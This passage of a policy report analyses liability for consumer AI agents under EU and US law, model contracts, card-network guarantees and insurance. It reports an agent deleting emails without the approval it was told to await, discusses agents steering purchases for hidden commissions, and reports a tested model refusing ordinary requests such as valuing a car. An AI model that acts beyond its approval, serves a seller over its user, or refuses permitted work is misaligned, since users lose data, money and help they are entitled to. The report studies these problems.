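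A claim over the $450 purchase also fails because the agent is not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and an agent that buys from the wrong seller is disloyal but not unsafe. ZwillGen saw this weakness in stretching the idea of a defect to cover conflicted design.

The directive could matter most to users of AI agents when they lose data. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source program, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval. The agent deleted emails without approval. If a defective commercial agent destroyed someone's family photographs in the same way, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, regardless of the operator's terms.

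Under the directive, once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. These rules would help a user who suspected steering in the $450 purchase, but the directive does not cover that loss, so the user has to rely on whatever national procedure provides.

EU countries must write the directive into their own law by December 9, 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally could not enforce the directive directly against a company, because directives bind governments, not private firms. But national judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. An operator might also argue that it released its agent before the deadline, and a user might reply that a later update changed the agent enough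 to make it a new product.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law to go with this one, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people bring claims under national rules on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output of its AI system. National law would still have decided which losses counted, so the proposal might have helped some people with purely financial losses. It would not have created a duty of loyalty or restricted contract terms. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

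A European user therefore has to seek the $25 or the $3,000 through another kind of claim, which the directive leaves in place. General unfair-terms law remains the better way to challenge an operator's exclusions of liability.

### State laws and bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out Air Canada's suggestion to the Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law creates no new duty and does not address contract terms. The operator could not blame the agent for booking the wrong dates, but it could still rely on its liability cap or argue that the user had caused the mistake.

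A New York bill introduced in 2025 would go further on disclaimers. It would make companies liable when their chatbots give materially misleading, incorrect or harmful information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm, and bar them from disclaiming that liability. The chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares in the Air Canada case fits that description almost exactly. The bill would be less useful when an agent makes a purchase without telling the user anything. An agent that said "I found you the best price" before paying $450 would have given false information, but one that simply completed the purchase might not have.

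North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, also from 2025, comes closer to a duty of loyalty. It would bar companies from designing chatbots, or using people's data, in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. The word "significantly" creates the same problem as "materially" in the Stanford proposal, because an operator could steer each user slightly and argue that the conflict with any one user's interests was too small to count. But the rule would apply to the company and its design choices, so a user would not need to prove the software's intent.

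### What each measure protects

The table compares the main measures. "Contract" includes terms of service.

| Measure | Duty | Who owes it | Can a contract waive it? | Who can sue | Losses that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Loyalty, care, data protection and records | The software; the company must take reasonable measures | No, even with the user's consent, but liability caps are not mentioned | FTC only | No damages claim for users; the FTC could seek fines and refunds |
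| Stanford proposal | Disclosure, no harmful steering, limited use of data, and approval for high-stakes actions | Developers and deployers, for the delegated task | Not specified, though users could consent to other uses of data | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Careful design, adequate warnings, kept promises and no dangerous defects | Developers, and deployers in some cases | No, but reasonable limits on liability are allowed | Individuals, classes, and state and US attorneys general | Financial loss, injury, property damage and some other harms |
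| Directive 2024/2853 (EU law) | No unsafe defects | Manufacturers and some other suppliers | No | Injured individuals | Injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not pure economic loss |
| AB 316 (California law) | None; removes the defense that the AI acted autonomously | Not applicable | Not addressed | Anyone with a claim under other law | Whatever the other law covers |
| New York chatbot bill | No materially misleading, incorrect or harmful information | Companies that deploy chatbots | No | Injured users | Financial loss and other demonstrable harm |

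## Operators that accept liability by contract

An operator can promise more than the law requires by writing a duty of loyalty into its terms and agreeing to pay when it breaks that duty. Greenwood surveyed leading consumer assistants, found none with such terms, and proposes a method for companies willing to offer them.

### Promising specific conduct

Under the method Greenwood calls Observable Contractual Loyalty, the operator lists in its contract what its agent will and will not do, in enough detail for someone to check. For example, it promises that no payment from a seller will influence a recommendation unless the agent discloses the payment, rather than promising to act in users' best interests. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty*, a summary from the Stanford project that commissioned the work, pairs each duty with a test of the agent's behavior.

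When an operator accepts liability by contract, users only have to show that it broke a written promise. They don't first have to persuade a court that it was a fiduciary, which is the hardest part of a loyalty claim. Greenwood argues that operators benefit too, because if they deny agency outright and the denial fails, a court may impose wider and less predictable duties than they would have chosen. Written promises don't rule that out, but under the rule from *Hospital Products* any fiduciary duty would at least have to be consistent with the contract.

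An operator can make these promises even if its model provider makes none, but it must then pay whatever it can't recover from the provider. It might owe a traveler $3,000 for a mistake by the model and recover much less, because the provider's contract limits the provider's liability.

The promises also have to be part of the user's agreement. According to Greenwood, a company that publishes such a contract without incorporating it into its terms is "performing, not contracting". The advertising pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI have the same weakness.

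### The model contract

Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2*, dated December 2025, is a short sample that companies would replace with terms drafted by their own lawyers. It makes the operator "the actual legal agent" and treats the software as part of the operator's service, so it avoids the problem in Senator Warner's draft of placing duties on a program. The operator takes on five duties:

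- **Act:** carry out the user's instructions faithfully, within the limits the user has set.
- **Loyalty:** avoid self-dealing, disclose conflicts before proceeding, resist outside influence unless the user knows and consents, and put the user's interests first.
- **Care:** work competently, and flag ambiguities and risks before doing anything irreversible.
- **Obedience:** stay within the authorized scope, and explain any refusal.
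- **Disclosure:** tell the user about conflicts, limitations and important developments, and provide evidence of what the agent did.

A separate file records the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. The user can withdraw any permission, and the operator then has 60 seconds to cut off the agent's access.

The loyalty clause applies to "all decisions", but a company adopting the contract would probably limit it to the delegated task, as the Stanford proposal for legislation does.

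The audit clause requires the operator to keep logs that can demonstrate compliance with every duty. This is stronger than the record-keeping duty in Warner's draft, because the logs would have to include the rejected $425 offer. But the clause sets no retention period, provides for no outside auditor, and includes no penalty for missing records.

### Who pays under clause 7

Clause 7 makes the operator liable for damage from actions that violate the contract or exceed the agent's authority, from failing to enforce the user's limits, and from security breaches. The user is liable for authorized actions and for instructions that lead to foreseeable harm. The two share liability if ambiguous instructions led to an unauthorized interpretation, or if both contributed to the harm.

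If the traveler asked for June 12 and the agent booked July 12, the operator owes the whole $3,000. Suppose instead that the traveler asked on a Thursday for a trip "next weekend" and the agent picked the wrong weekend. The operator could call the instruction ambiguous and offer half, though clause 7 gives no proportions. The traveler could reply that the duty of care required the agent to ask before making an irreversible booking, so the operator broke the contract and owes everything. The traveler has the better argument, because a duty to flag ambiguities does little for users who still have to pay when the agent ignores it. A better clause would make the operator pay if its agent booked without showing the user the dates, and the user pay if they had approved them.

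The contract also doesn't rank the user's spending authorization against the operator's duty of loyalty, and the two conflict over the $450 purchase. The user authorized spending up to $500, so the operator could argue that the purchase was within scope and the user should bear the loss. The user would answer that the operator should bear it because the hidden commission broke the duty of loyalty. A court would probably favor the user, since the user authorized the spending but not the commission.

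The user would then recover the $25. Clause 7 covers only damages, so it does not entitle the user to the operator's $20 commission. But the user would have a strong claim to the commission under ordinary agency law, because the contract names the operator as the user's agent and lets the user give instructions and end the relationship.

The model contract is generous to users in having no liability cap or arbitration clause, but it has no provision on whether the operator can change the terms. If an operator attached the contract to terms of service that it could amend at will, the operator might remove clause 7 just as users started to rely on it. The operator could prevent this by promising that no change will affect past transactions and that any cut in its liability will apply only to users who separately accept it.

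The contract also doesn't require the operator to be able to pay. If a startup with $2 million owed its users $25 million for a million overpriced purchases, the users would receive at most eight cents on the dollar. They might recover more from an operator that capped its liability but had insurance or had set money aside.

### The right to undo an error

The Loyal Agents contract also lets the user repudiate (refuse to be bound by) a transaction if the agent gave no chance to review and correct it. This right is based on section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. Where the statutory right applies, the parties cannot change it by agreement (Illinois General Assembly, *815 ILCS 333/10*, 2021).

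The statute is much narrower than the contract suggests. West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's automated system. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* requires the shopper to tell the seller about the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.

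In the wrong-dates trip, the agent made the error, though a court might treat the agent as the traveler's tool and its mistake as the traveler's own. But an airline's website usually shows the dates before payment, which would defeat the claim even though only software processed them. The statute provides no remedy for the $450 purchase, because the user made no error.

The operator can promise a wider right to a refund by contract, but the airline and the hotel have not agreed to it and can keep the payment, so the operator would have to pay the refund itself. According to a note in the contract, an operator that skips confirmation to increase sales accepts the risk of refunds.

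### The April 2026 tests

Greenwood tested these duties on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old in April 2026. The model was given the duties and a sample set of permissions in its system prompt, then replied to 47 requests. Automated checks tested for particular behavior, and a larger model, gpt-4o, graded each reply as a whole. The model passed on 33 of the 40 consumer requests and all seven business requests.

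In all seven failures, the agent refused a request it should have accepted. When asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, it replied that it was authorized only to carry out transactions with certain sellers. It declined to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. Clause 7 could make the problem of wrongful refusals worse in practice. An operator pays when its agent does the wrong thing, but a user who gets no help will rarely be able to prove a loss, so a wrongful refusal costs the operator less than a wrongful action.

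Only two of the 40 consumer scenarios were conflict-of-interest tests that the agent passed. In one of them, the agent was expected to disclose its links to sellers clearly, but it recommended three televisions without doing so, and the grader gave it 0.5 out of 1.

Two passes are hardly any evidence of loyalty. An agent that gave in to commissions half the time would pass both tests one time in four. A tester would need about 300 passes in a row on independent, representative scenarios to be 95% confident that an agent gives in less than 1% of the time.

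The overall score is also imprecise. Even if the 40 scenarios were a random sample of what people ask agents to do, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Greenwood chose the scenarios to test particular duties, so they were not a random sample. The agent's perfect score for offering users a chance to confirm is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes requests such as the Honda question, where there was nothing to confirm.

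Although the sample is small, seven similar refusals are enough to suggest a common fault in this model. The tests also show that contractual duties can be turned into checks that other people can repeat. They cannot measure how often a current agent with access to real shops and real money would put a seller's interests first.

### Why legal software companies accept a limited role

Legal software suppliers accept an agent's role because of attorney-client privilege, which in the United States keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court. Sharing those communications with an outsider can destroy the protection. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an outsider who acts as the lawyer's agent and is needed to help the lawyer give advice. Suppliers therefore often agree to act only on the law firm's instructions,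 keep its data confidential and use that data for no other purpose.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant without such an arrangement used the consumer version of Claude on his own initiative to prepare material for his defense. The court held, on several grounds, that the privilege did not protect the material. Greenwood notes that the court left open whether the result might differ if a lawyer had directed the work.

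In healthcare, OpenAI and Anthropic also sign special agreements with some customers that handle patient data, but Anthropic's agreement does not cover its Free, Pro, Max or Team plans.

These examples are only a partial precedent for a loyal shopping agent. The suppliers mainly promise to protect information, which costs them less than paying for bad purchases. Their customers have lawyers and can refuse to buy. It is also unclear how common the practice is, because Greenwood describes it as dominant in legal technology in one place and attributes it to "some" established suppliers in another.

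### Guarantees for agents' mistakes

The clearest promise to pay consumers for an agent's mistakes comes from a card company. In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by AI agent error. In American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company presents this as a future benefit, with full terms still to come. The outline already contains several conditions:

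- The customer must have an eligible US credit card, and the agent must be registered with American Express.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer authenticated as their intended purchase.
- The purchase must deviate from that record.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where possible.
- American Express may reject a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" product.

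The outline sets no maximum. It covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error, but American Express can change the terms at any time.

The traveler with the wrong dates would have a good claim for the $3,000 if the record contained the right dates. A claim over the $450 purchase would fail, because the purchase matches an instruction to buy the item for less than $500. Even if the instruction had been to find the cheapest offer, it might be hard to verify whether the agent had followed it, since American Express would have to find out what other sellers were charging at the time. The guarantee covers failures of care, but an agent can be disloyal while staying within its instructions.

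American Express has a commercial reason to accept the cost. Its head of innovation, Luke Gebb, said that agents will improve and that confident customers will make more transactions on its network (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). At the earlier error rate of one booking in 1,000, full compensation for non-refundable trips would cost 0.1% of their price, far less than merchants usually pay to accept a card.

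Mastercard has been less definite about liability. In September 2026 it launched a virtual card that lets an agent buy things without checking in before each purchase. Its Verifiable Intent system records what the cardholder authorized. Mastercard told Fortune that cardholders would keep their usual protections, but Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that it did not specify who would be responsible for a purchase outside the instructions. A record of the instructions helps show that the agent made a mistake, but someone still has to agree to pay for it.

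The user's rights may also depend on whether the agent used a credit or debit card, since the two give different grounds for disputing a purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney on that panel thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

In China, Alipay is extending its "Full Compensation" account protection program to payments by AI agents. The user must authorize each payment, so the program may help more with a stolen account than with a bad purchase that the user approved.

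Some guarantees cover much less than their names suggest. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin to businesses, advertises a "Million Dollar Guarantee". Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a dissatisfied new customer can get back what it spent on Fin, up to $1 million, if it asks within 90 days and has used the agent for at least 250 paid conversations. A business that had spent $2,000 on Fin and lost $50,000 through Fin's mistakes would get $2,000. Intercom also offers high-volume customers in a special program $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of queries. This penalizes Intercom for poor performance but does not compensate the people who received wrong answers.

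### Insurance

Operators can also buy insurance against claims. Armilla AI (2026) sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and in January 2026 it announced limits of up to $25 million per organization. Its policy covers claims over agents' incorrect decisions and misuse of tools, and over other people's financial losses from inaccurate output.

Another company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines a technical standard, independent audits and insurance. According to Fortune (2025), the price of cover depends on how safe the system is, which gives operators a reason to improve. ElevenLabs, which provides voice agents to businesses, obtained a policy after 5,835 tests of its agents. Its announcement compares insuring the agents to insuring employees but does not state the policy's limit or exclusions.

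A liability policy pays only when the operator owes somebody money. If a valid clause caps the wrong-dates claim at $100, the insurer owes at most $100 for it, even under a $25 million policy. An operator that advertises its insurance therefore promises users very little unless its terms also accept liability.

Ordinary business insurance is becoming less useful for covering liability that an AI operator accepts by contract. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's review of the insurance market, reports that a standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January 2026. Some insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to other policies, including fiduciary liability insurance, which mostly protects people who run employee benefit plans. Fenwick describes specialized AI cover as still in its early stages. An operator that accepts more liability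 should check that its insurance covers it.

Insurance is also poorly suited to covering disloyalty. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so an insurer that would cover the trip booked for the wrong dates might refuse to cover hidden commissions. That exclusion seems right, because an operator insured against liability for hidden commissions would have little reason to give them up.

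### Selling loyalty as a premium feature

Greenwood suggests that operators could sell "agency-grade" service to anyone willing to pay. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, which Greenwood wrote after a 2025 workshop, predicts that a fiduciary promise could attract users who want an agent they can trust.

There may well be demand for operators that accept liability by contract. In September 2026 a group of global banks warned that consumers were unsure whether AI agents were on their side, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). In a survey by the payments company ACI Worldwide, which Sataua cites, only 7% of fashion shoppers in the US and UK would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions set in advance. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) blame such reluctance on a "guarantee gap". They say better safety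 techniques make failures rarer, but users who cannot limit their losses will still delegate only low-risk tasks.

But a dishonest operator can make the same promise. Suppose a user makes four purchases like the $450 one each year. A loyal agent would save the user $100, and its operator would give up $80 in commissions. The operator could charge $90 for loyalty and both would gain. But if the user thinks only half the operators that promise loyalty keep their word, the promise is worth $50 to the user, and an honest operator can't afford to sell it at that price. A dishonest operator would still profit because it keeps the $80 in commissions. An honest operator can stay in business only if users are at least 80% sure that it will keep its word.

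Accepting liability would do little to convince them. On the earlier assumptions about how many users notice a hidden commission and file a claim, the expected payout is 2.5 cents per purchase. A dishonest operator could promise to repay every proven overcharge in full and expect to pay an average of 10 cents per user per year.

A guarantee against booking errors is more informative, because travelers notice when the dates are wrong. An operator whose agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as a rival's can expect to pay about a tenth as much in claims. It can therefore offer the guarantee more cheaply, so users can learn something about an operator's reliability from whether it offers the guarantee and at what price.

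To verify an operator's loyalty, users need someone to inspect its business. Consumer Reports recommends independent audits and simulated purchases because a claim of loyalty in the terms of service is not enough. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to study which trustmarks, or certification labels, work for consumers. A label would spare users from reading the contract or the audit, but it would help only if the auditor could see the commission agreements and the offers the agent rejected.
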